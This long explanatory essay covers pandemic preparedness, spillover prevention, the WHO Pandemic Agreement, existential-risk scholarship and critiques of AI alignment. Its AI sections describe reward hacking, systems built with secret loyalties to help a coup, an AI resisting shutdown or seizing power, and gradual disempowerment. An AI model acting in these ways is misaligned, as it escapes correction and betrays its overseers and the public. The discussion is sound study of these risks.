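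Before 2020, experts had scored countries on pandemic preparedness based on their laboratories, laws and emergency plans, among other things. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tested whether these scores predicted how 177 countries fared between January 2020 and September 2021. They adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions that governments cannot quickly change, such as altitude, season, population density and income. They made similar adjustments, mainly for age, to the share of infected people who died. They then compared the results with 28 other factors, one at a time, including the preparedness scores, hospital beds, corruption, inequality and trust.

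The preparedness scores had no meaningful relation to infections or to deaths among the infected, but countries with more trust had fewer infections. The statistical model implies 12.9% fewer infections worldwide if every country had had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, which ranked higher than about three-quarters of the countries. It implies 40.3% fewer (uncertainty range 24% to 51%) if people everywhere had been at least as likely as Danes to say that most people can be trusted. Trust had no clear relation to the risk of dying once infected, which suggests that it affects distancing and vaccination more than the quality of hospital care.

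Both percentages rest on the assumption that trust caused the difference, which Bollyky and colleagues say their study could not establish. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and less inequality, and testing one factor at a time cannot separate their effects. The infection rates are estimates from a model, because most countries never counted most infections. Background conditions and trust together left about 60% of the variation between countries unexplained. The relationship also appeared in the first ten months, so vaccine acceptance can't fully explain it.

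Evidence from within the United States is stronger on vaccines. Jacob Wallace and colleagues at Yale compared death records with voter registrations in Florida and Ohio. Registered Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates until vaccines became available to all adults in the spring of 2021. After that, the rate was 43% higher among Republicans, who were more likely to refuse vaccination. Distrust had led to few extra deaths in 2020, but it led to many more once there was a vaccine to refuse.

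The finding about preparedness is less secure. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, higher scores correlated with more deaths early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that well-prepared countries also count their cases and deaths more completely, which makes them look worse than countries that miss most of theirs. After adjusting for under-reporting and age, they found that higher scores correlated with lower death rates. Laboratories and plans probably help, but they could not compensate when leaders ignored the plans or citizens did not follow their leaders.

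Health workers have sometimes rebuilt public trust during an emergency. In the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, officials in Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and look for sick people. Bollyky and colleagues credit this kind of work with helping to end the epidemic before regulators had approved any Ebola vaccine.

### Stopping viruses at their source

In 1998 a new virus called Nipah began killing pig farmers in Malaysia. More than a hundred people died. Fruit bats had fed in mango trees planted beside the pens, pigs ate the fruit the bats dropped, and a large, crowded farm gave the virus enough animals to keep spreading. Clearing forest also pushes wild animals and livestock together, and wildlife markets bring together species that would never meet in nature.

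Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022), in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, estimated that reducing these contacts would cost about $20 billion a year. They proposed watching for spillover, building databases of animal viruses, managing the wildlife trade better, and greatly reducing deforestation. To estimate the losses from outbreaks, they counted the deaths from every new animal virus since 1918 that killed at least ten people. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the lives lost are worth at least $350 billion a year, and direct economic losses add $212 billion. On those figures, prevention would pay for itself if it reduced the losses by about 4%.

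The calculation depends heavily on the 1918 influenza. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* points out that this pandemic, which struck before antibiotics existed, raises the estimate of yearly deaths almost tenfold, to 3.3 million. Without it, the yearly loss of life would be worth somewhat under $40 billion, at the same low value of about $106,000 per life. Prevention would then have to avert about half of all deaths from new viruses to be worth $20 billion in lives alone. Counting economic losses would lower that threshold, as would using the higher values that rich countries usually place on a life.

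Leaving out COVID-19, the worst pandemic in a century, would understate the risk of pandemics, though. *Infectious disease and economics* cites a World Bank estimate that six outbreaks between 1997 and 2009 cost an average of $6.7 billion a year. On that evidence, a government in 2009 might have thought it wasteful to spend $20 billion a year on prevention, ten years before COVID-19 arrived. More seriously, comparing costs with losses does not show how many spillovers the measures would prevent. The measures also would not stop a virus from escaping from a laboratory, which some scientists and intelligence agencies still consider a possible origin of COVID-19.

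Coronaviruses are one of the critics' better examples of a danger coming back. The first SARS virus probably reached people through civets and other wild animals sold for food in southern China. Health workers ended that outbreak in 2003 by isolating patients. China banned the trade, but lifted most of the ban within months. MERS, a related virus that people catch from camels, followed in 2012, and COVID-19 in 2019. The conditions that let these viruses reach people were still there after the first outbreak ended. However, a vaccine can't have made governments lose interest, because the first outbreak ended without one.

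Efforts to prevent pathogens from spilling over from animals to people were weak long before 2020. That October, weeks before the first COVID-19 vaccinations, the international biodiversity panel IPBES wrote that existing prevention was "based on containment and control after a disease has emerged" (quoted in *The ethical considerations of primordial pandemic prevention from a one health perspective*). In 2023, *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* made the same criticism of the World Bank's new Pandemic Fund and the draft of an international agreement. The best-known American programme for finding animal viruses, PREDICT, ran from 2009 to 2020. *Interventions to Reduce Risk for Pathogen Spillover and Early Disease Spread* warns that such work depends on government priorities, which change. USAID, which funded PREDICT, closed in 2025. Spillover prevention seems to have been neglected for a long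 time, and there is little sign that vaccines drew effort away from it.

Reform has also been harder than its supporters sometimes suggest. In November 2020, Denmark's government ordered the killing of all the country's roughly 15 million farmed mink after a mutated form of the coronavirus spread from them to people. It had no legal authority for the order, the agriculture minister resigned, and mink farming became legal again in 2023. *The infectious disease trap of animal agriculture* describes a broader problem with livestock farming. Raising animals outdoors takes more land and so clears more forest, while packing them into sheds helps disease spread. Reducing both dangers at once would mean eating less meat, but demand is still rising in most of the world.

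Defenders of vaccines can fairly reply that none of this would have helped anyone in 2020, when the virus had already spread. In the study that CIDRAP describes, India and the United States together accounted for 37% of the lives saved. Neither country had first solved its social and political problems. India was still poor, with crowded cities and underfunded hospitals, and the United States had deep political divisions and millions of people without health insurance. Vaccines could succeed in both because a vaccine contains most of what it needs to work, unlike Sarewitz and Nelson's example of reading lessons. But this argument applies only during an emergency. In the decades between emergencies, governments could pay for prevention at source without giving up any vaccine research.

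### The Pandemic Agreement

Early warning and fast vaccine development both depend on countries sharing what they find, and unequal access to vaccines gives some countries a reason not to. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could not have afforded. Unequal access is a social cause of pandemic risk that the technology does not address, and it can stop the technology from working.

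In December 2021, when rich countries were giving third doses of COVID-19 vaccines and most Africans had not had a first, governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The vaccines' unequal distribution helped prompt this effort, so in this case a technical solution led to political action instead of crowding it out. On 20 May 2025, member states adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Under it, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and medicines available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

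None of this is in force, because the governments left the hardest part to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The annex would set how countries share dangerous viruses and their genetic sequences, and what they get in return. The agreement cannot take effect without it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On 22 May 2026, WHO's members gave themselves another year to finish the annex.

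*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. African governments want countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data, with companies getting access only after signing a binding contract to share the benefits. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases, some of them open to anyone. It warns that heavy obligations at the start of research would slow the work and drive companies to get their data elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover.

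The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement, though the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for submitting the annex to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members. If the Assembly adopts the annex, sixty countries must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026 and is not taking part in the talks.

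## The study of existential risk and its preference for protective technology

Researchers in a small field study nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced AI and other extreme dangers together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Researchers in the field have since advised the British government and influenced a report by the UN Secretary-General. Critics, some of whom worked at these institutes, say these researchers would rather invent protective technology than change the institutions that create the danger.

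### Building the protection first

Much of the field's practical advice follows a principle that Bostrom called differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. As an example, Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that vaccines could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas if people had invented them before ships began to cross the oceans.

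Protection can take several forms. The locks on nuclear weapons make the weapons themselves safer. Seat belts reduce the harm from a crash without changing the car's engine or speed. The chemicals that replaced CFCs did the same job with less risk.

Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technology partly because bans have a mixed record. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please dairy farmers, and people eat it today. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption but failed because code was too easy to copy. Governments had more success in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. The most advanced AI is a mixed case by these criteria, since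 it needs enormous data centres but many people want it.

He also argues that the number of actors matters. If twenty laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release something dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A protective project benefits from the same arithmetic, because only one of many possible funders has to see its value.

Sandberg also adopts Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for when technological fixes work. Encryption that quantum computers cannot break fits these rules well, because engineers know the threat in advance and the encryption addresses it directly. AI fits them less well. Sandberg warns that the strategy is less reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects nobody can predict, yet he treats making AI safe before it becomes very powerful as a clear case for using it.

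The strategy relies on people who control research money. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, addresses it to government funders and regulators, philanthropists, and companies acting from social responsibility. They must be able to tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. Soviet censors failed to do this in the 1960s, when they let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used the work to design stealth aircraft. Even with good foresight, a company that expects to profit from a dangerous technology will have little reason to wait for the protective one unless a regulator makes it wait.

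### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Protection may also arrive too late, or be impossible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom suggests that nuclear weapons might have been one if they could be made from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, rather than requiring plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Somebody would eventually have used them to destroy a city, and governments could not have prevented this by confiscating all the glass.

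Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

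Bostrom does consider social causes, but he argues that working on one of them, the number of people with destructive motives, might achieve little. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilization if enough people wanted to use it, and the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of people with such motives would then lower the chance of disaster by only log₁₀2 ÷ 6, or about five percentage points. Bostrom's rough estimate is a reduction of 5% or 10%. The result depends on the uncertainty being this wide. Halving would help much more if the weapon were known to need almost as many users as there are would-be attackers.

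He reaches a different conclusion about states. If a technology rewards whoever strikes first, only a few governments matter, and changing their attitudes could help a great deal. The danger would be far smaller if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Bostrom describes a system of constant surveillance to guard against weapons that anyone could make. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings, and officers would step in when it detected something suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person the system would cost less than 1% of world output each year. For conflicts between states, he considers a global authority, which could be a treaty organisation or a dominant superpower.

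Bostrom says he has not decided whether either would be desirable overall. He notes that surveillance could help despots and that a world government could fall into the wrong hands with no rival left to resist it. But he worries that building such a system would take years, while instructions for a simple weapon could spread within days, so he considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

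Bostrom traces the "root cause" of the danger to weak policing within states and weak cooperation between them, so his account does not hide the political causes. But his solution requires more trust in whoever holds power than most people have.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants protection without a central authority. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that let them protect themselves, such as air filters against disease and software that is hard to hack. He doubts that the profit motive alone will produce enough of them.

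Big Think presents d/acc as designed for a society that has lost faith in its institutions. In 2025, 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 73% in 1958. But protective technology often depends on trust too, as was clear when some people refused COVID-19 vaccines. It is also not always clear what counts as defensive, since a missile shield can provoke an arms build-up.

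Buterin has moved towards central controls for AI. In January 2025 he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). If liability proved insufficient, a global "soft pause" built into industrial AI hardware could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. Somebody would have to decide when to trigger the pause, so even a strategy meant to avoid central authority needs some.

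### Cremer and Kemp's critique

The best-known criticism came from within the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp at the one in Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call the field's most influential school the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable for people to go beyond their present biology, for example by living much longer or becoming far more intelligent.
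- Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the very long-run future.

Together these beliefs can make almost any reduction in existential risk look more important than helping people now. One low estimate puts the number of future people at 10¹⁶, even if nobody ever leaves Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average, more than there are people alive today.

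The beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and he has written that failing to reach "technological maturity" would be such a loss. Cremer and Kemp point out that under this definition, a fair and sustainable society could last a billion years and still count as an existential catastrophe because its technology had stopped advancing. They expect few people to agree that it is one. If halting progress is a catastrophe, then banning dangerous technologies looks almost as bad as suffering their effects.

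Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field treats technological advance as given. They cite, for example, *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. He recommends research on alignment, but not delaying or stopping development. Cremer and Kemp observe that researchers in the field are much more willing to restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They suspect this is because AI, unlike dangerous viruses, is central to the researchers' hopes for the future. Sandberg's criteria suggest that another reason could also be that a ban on AI would be harder to enforce, since far more people and companies want it.

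Cremer and Kemp argue that governments can hold technology back, and cite the 1976 treaty against using weather as a weapon, which followed American attempts to prolong the monsoon in Vietnam. Sandberg also cites the treaty, but adds that the technology was limited and unreliable. These flaws made it easier to give up than an effective weapon would have been.

Critics also accuse the field of equating risk with hazards, such as a virus or an asteroid. Disaster experts consider how exposed and vulnerable people are as well, and whether the response could itself do harm. A list of hazards would leave out, for example, the link between trust and COVID-19 infections.

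Cremer and Kemp worry most about the harm done by responses to existential risk. Governments often use emergencies to take powers that they later keep, and extinction would be the greatest emergency. Cremer and Kemp also note that the armies, technology companies and powerful states that would run Bostrom's surveillance system are the main creators of the dangers it is meant to prevent.

Their main remedy is democracy. They want citizens' assemblies to discuss which risks are worth taking and to approve the field's policy recommendations. They also want the field to include scholars from more varied backgrounds, state its moral assumptions more clearly, and separate the study of how people might die out from judgments about which futures are good. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and mathematical work suggesting that diverse groups solve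 problems better than uniform groups of experts.

There is less evidence that more democratic decision-making would reduce global risks. A democracy built the first nuclear weapons, and democracies have emitted much of the carbon dioxide now in the air. Citizens' assemblies also need others to act on their advice. France's assembly on climate made 149 proposals in 2020, and the government weakened or dropped many of them.

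### Do the moral beliefs matter?

Defenders reply that people can want to prevent human extinction without holding these beliefs. About 8 billion people are alive today. A programme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives on average. If it cost $1 billion, that would be $1,250 per life, far less than rich countries routinely pay for medical care that saves a life. The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-ten-thousand figure, which nobody can measure.

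Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction, but deny that those views also support putting the far future ahead of people alive now or treating a lack of new technology as a disaster. The defenders' reply is therefore a good argument for preventing nuclear war or a deadly pandemic, but it does not justify refusing to consider halting some technologies.

The label "techno-utopian" is also loaded, since many of the people it covers spend their careers warning about technology. Cremer and Kemp call it an ideal type, much as "capitalism" describes countries that differ in many ways, and concede that individual thinkers vary. That makes the label convenient but hard to test. A researcher who worries about AI for the sake of people alive today may share none of the three beliefs and still recommend the same technical work.

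### Kemp on power and collapse

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp later gave his own account of what causes these dangers, based on the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over about 5,000 years. He uses "Goliaths" for societies in which a few people dominate the rest by force. He argues that as their rulers took more from everyone else and fought among themselves, these societies became less able to withstand drought, disease or invasion. He blames today's largest risks on a small number of powerful groups, including armies, fossil fuel companies and technology firms. His remedies include citizens' assemblies and a cap on personal wealth.

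Critics could argue that concentrated power is what Link and Phelan call a fundamental cause. It has produced nuclear weapons, most fossil fuel emissions and now advanced AI. But it has also helped to solve global problems. The ozone negotiations, for example, were easier because only a few companies produced CFCs. So we can't predict from concentration alone whether a danger will grow or shrink.

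Kemp and Bostrom both look for political root causes but reach nearly opposite conclusions. Bostrom fears that too many people will be able to cause a catastrophe and nobody will be able to stop them. Kemp is worried about a few people who can cause one without being held to account. The historical evidence so far supports Kemp. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a vast scale and had money and trained scientists, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people, whereas states have killed tens of millions. Bostrom's argument is about weapons that nobody has invented yet, so it can't be refuted by past events.

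The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a perfectly obedient AI could still do enormous damage if it served a violent ruler or a cult. He thinks the danger comes from how much power the technology confers, whoever controls it. His explanation also includes institutions, since he expects simple recipes for mass destruction to emerge if discovery continues under "our existing institutions of technocratic capitalism".

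### What papers on AI risk leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for such explanations in academic papers. On 27 September 2024, they searched the journal databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that linked AI with existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction, or loss of control. They found 233 entries and kept 81 after removing duplicates, reading the abstracts, and then reading the remaining papers more closely. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

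Almost none of the papers discussed the political, economic and material conditions AI depends on, such as investment, chips and data centres. Only one explicitly addressed the strategic interests and power of large technology companies. It compared runaway AI to a market economy that already pursues returns on capital without regard for anything else. Most of the others treated AI as an agent whose abilities simply keep growing.

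This is good evidence that discussion of social causes is scarce in one body of writing, but weaker evidence about the whole field. Bareis and colleagues kept only papers in English that focused mainly on existential risk, so they could easily have missed a study of chip exports or competition law. They acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Much of the debate also takes place in books, blogs and reports, which the databases mostly leave out.

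Bareis and colleagues go further and call the feared futures "wishful worries" rather than plausible paths that governments should prioritize. Their counts cannot support that, because a paper can omit who owns the data centres and still be right that an AI system could escape control. They also draw on an argument that diminishing returns would slow AI down, but rapid progress since then has weakened that argument.

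### Grants and staff

Funding also shows what the field attends to. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It also spent $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which studies policy. In 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single call for technical research on AI safety.

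Staff numbers have changed more clearly. In 2022 Benjamin Hilton estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, roughly three-quarters of them on technical research. Stephen McAleese put the total at about 1,100 in 2025.

| Kind of work on AI safety | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 300 | about 600 |
| Governance, policy, advocacy and other work | about 100 | about 500 |

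Both estimates are rough, and the two men may have drawn the boundaries differently. Hilton thought the true total could be from 200 to 1,000. Still, technical work roughly doubled while the other kinds grew about fivefold, which is the opposite of what we would expect if technical work were crowding them out.

Even accurate figures for the shares of funding that go to technical and governance work could not show that technical work hides social causes. A laboratory that trains AI models needs expensive computers, while a legal scholar mostly needs a salary, so equal spending would not mean equal effort. The categories are also misleading. An engineer who designs a way to check compliance with a treaty counts as technical but supports a political agreement. A policy researcher may write safety standards that leave a company's incentives unchanged. Governance's share can also fall while spending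 on it rises. If technical spending grew from $20 million to $60 million and governance spending doubled from $10 million to $20 million, governance's share would drop from a third to a quarter.

A field this small is also entitled to specialise. Far more people already work on inequality, corporate power and democratic reform, and few of them know how to test an AI model. This defence is weaker when the specialists advise governments, because ministers may mistake a list of technical projects for a complete plan. The field's dependence on a few donors makes the problem worse. Cremer and Kemp said that, before they published, colleagues had worried that their criticism would cost them or their institutes funding.

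Many in the field now seek laws and limits on AI development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill that would have required safety testing and made companies liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group's researchers want the kind of restraint that Cremer and Kemp said the field was ignoring, but they still think people can postpone superintelligence but not prevent it.

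## AI alignment research

Much of the technical research on AI safety concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Critics say that even complete success would not change who controls AI or the economic pressures on the companies that build it. Some add that alignment makes matters worse by making powerful AI easier to sell.

### How developers train a system to behave

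The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a machine a purpose should be sure it is the purpose they really want. This is hard with modern AI, because programmers do not write a chatbot's behaviour line by line. They train it in stages:

1. A neural network learns to predict how pieces of text continue. It can then write fluently, but it will continue a recipe for poison as readily as one for soup.
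2. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one.
3. A second model learns from these choices how to score new answers.
4. A training program adjusts the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

The last step is a form of reinforcement learning, which means training by trial, error and reward. The reward comes from what researchers call a grader, which in some systems is an AI model that applies written principles and in programming is often an automatic test. After training, researchers put the system in difficult situations, monitor what it does, and examine its internal workings for hidden aims.

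Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite two well-known examples of programs that did well in training for the wrong reason. One was meant to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. Another, built to diagnose pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

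Gerrit Großmann, a computer scientist, doubts that anyone can rule out such failures in general. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites mathematical results showing that no procedure can certify every possible AI system in every situation. These results are about the worst case, and engineers routinely check particular programs even though no method can check all of them. His point about scale is harder to answer. A system that fails once in a million uses fails a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

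### Whose goals?

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% did not define values and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. 82% used preferences in place of values, usually measured by which of two answers a rater picked. In one of the papers, OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their method matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly hired raters and the researchers themselves.

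The figure for preferences partly reflects how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started from four influential papers, mostly about learning from human feedback, and looked only at later work that cited them. But the neglect of whose values count is striking, because researchers in this field often talk about benefiting humanity.

Defenders reply that preventing a catastrophe does not require agreement on values. People disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, but almost nobody wants an AI system to copy itself onto other people's computers and resist being switched off. So the objection works well against a company that says it has aligned its product with human values, but much less well against research on keeping control of AI. Some philosophers suggest using a fair procedure to choose the principles an AI system follows. Großmann finds this more plausible than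 looking for the one correct set of values, but points out that people would then have to agree on what makes a procedure fair.

A more serious problem is the one Nielsen raised, that a perfectly obedient system serves whoever gives it orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one leader. A developer could also build in a secret loyalty or keep the most powerful systems to itself. According to the paper, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk.

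A plot that needs many helpers is hard to keep secret. Suppose it requires 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI does the work of all but ten of them, the chance of keeping the secret rises to about 90%. Real soldiers influence one another's decisions, so the true figures would be different, but replacing people with AI would still remove a safeguard that exists without being written into any constitution.

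An AI-assisted coup is the clearest case in which success at alignment, in the narrow sense of obedience, could increase a danger, because a plotter could not rely on a system that might ignore instructions. Developers can train a system to refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier might refuse, but then somebody has to decide which orders it refuses.

Technical work is still part of the remedy. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, which takes the same skills as looking for any other hidden aim. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, and AI projects to share their best systems with more than one group. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the forum LessWrong pointed out that a plotter who hands military work to AI, and has few people left to watch it, also makes it easier for a misaligned system to take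 power for itself.

### When obedient systems do harm together

Großmann's third claim is that aligning each AI system would not make a society full of them safe. He starts with how systems affect their surroundings. In one model of predictive policing, software sends more officers to an area, they record more crime there, and the software then sends still more officers. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

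Small changes can also have large effects. A group of hackers might give up on a target because it runs unfamiliar software. An AI system that explains the software, interprets error messages and adapts existing code may do nothing forbidden at any step, but together these steps could make the attack possible. Public offices face a similar problem when paperwork becomes quick to produce. Anyone could always send an agency hundreds of objections, but few did because it took so long.

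Großmann's most direct evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents work together. Shen and colleagues built teams from models that Anthropic had trained to follow the principles it wrote for Claude. The teams were better than single models at meeting business goals but worse on ethics. As Großmann concedes, none of the experiments he cites established that the individual agents were fully aligned to begin with. The experiments therefore show only that today's safety training doesn't carry over reliably to groups, which is weaker than his claim about perfectly aligned systems.

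Researchers could try to align the whole group instead. Großmann answers that the group then deals with other groups, companies and governments, so the problem recurs at that level.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over the work, these institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if nobody plans it and no AI system rebels.

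Imagine a hundred companies, each with obedient AI. Each sells $100 million of goods a year at a profit of $10 million. One company then replaces half its staff with AI and cuts its prices by 15%. For simplicity, every company keeps selling the same quantity of goods.

| Millions of dollars a year | Before | Company that switches to AI | Rival that matches the price but keeps its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
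| Sales | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| AI | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Other costs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Profit | 10 | 15 | −5 |

The rivals have to switch too or go out of business. Once all hundred have switched, workers as a group earn half as much. Even with prices 15% lower, they can buy about 41% less than before, unless those who lost their jobs find new ones.

The government then proposes a tax on AI to support these workers, which would cost each company $5 million a year. A well-argued objection from one company lowers the chance of the tax passing by half a percentage point, which saves that company $25,000 a year on average. When lawyers charged $200,000 to write one, no company would have paid for it. If AI can write it for $5,000, all hundred companies will send one. If the effects added up, the chance of the tax passing would fall by 50 percentage points. Officials would probably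 learn to discount a hundred similar letters. The workers could also use cheap AI to lobby, though they would have less money to spend on lobbying.

Every AI system in this story did what its owner asked, so better alignment would not have changed the outcome. The companies are in the same position as the herders in Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons", who each gain by adding animals to a shared pasture and together ruin it.

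Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a government redistributes wealth by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens will depend on the government but it will no longer depend on them. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. They propose taxes on AI income, human oversight of important decisions, and AI systems that represent ordinary people's interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because any country that adopts them loses wealth to others, and they say that nobody has a convincing plan.

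The example also exposes a gap in the argument. If the AI systems are obedient, somebody still gives the orders. The hundred companies have concentrated power by making their owners richer and their workers weaker, but people as a whole have not lost control. For everyone to be disempowered, the owners must also hand over their decisions to the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force them to, because a company that waits for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't. It is plausible that owners would hand over decisions about prices and supplies for this reason, but less plausible that they would give up the power to overrule the system, particularly if an honest AI adviser warned them of what was at stake.

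In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher in Prague, argues that such scenarios portray people as too passive. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, and fear of losing their livelihoods could likewise move people to act long before AI had taken over most jobs.

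In the example, millions of people who had just lost much of their income could still vote. But Kulveit and colleagues can reply that strikes work because employers need workers, and that AI could also help governments suppress unrest. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while companies and armies still depend on people, so the timing of political action matters more than Jedlička's general point about human agency suggests.

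### Would a different economy make AI safer?

The ecological economist Daniel O'Neill and his colleagues trace the danger from AI to the pursuit of economic growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), they argue that an economy that does not serve human wellbeing is unlikely to produce AI that does. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits instead of producing ever more.

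In part of their argument, they confuse an economy's goal with an AI system's goal. They say that developing AI in a growing economy would train it to pursue exponential growth. But during training, a grader scores answers and completed tasks, not national income. A company that wants growth may train a system to write good code, and a public laboratory might use the same tests. The economy influences which systems companies build and how fast they release them, but it does not directly supply the goals the systems learn.

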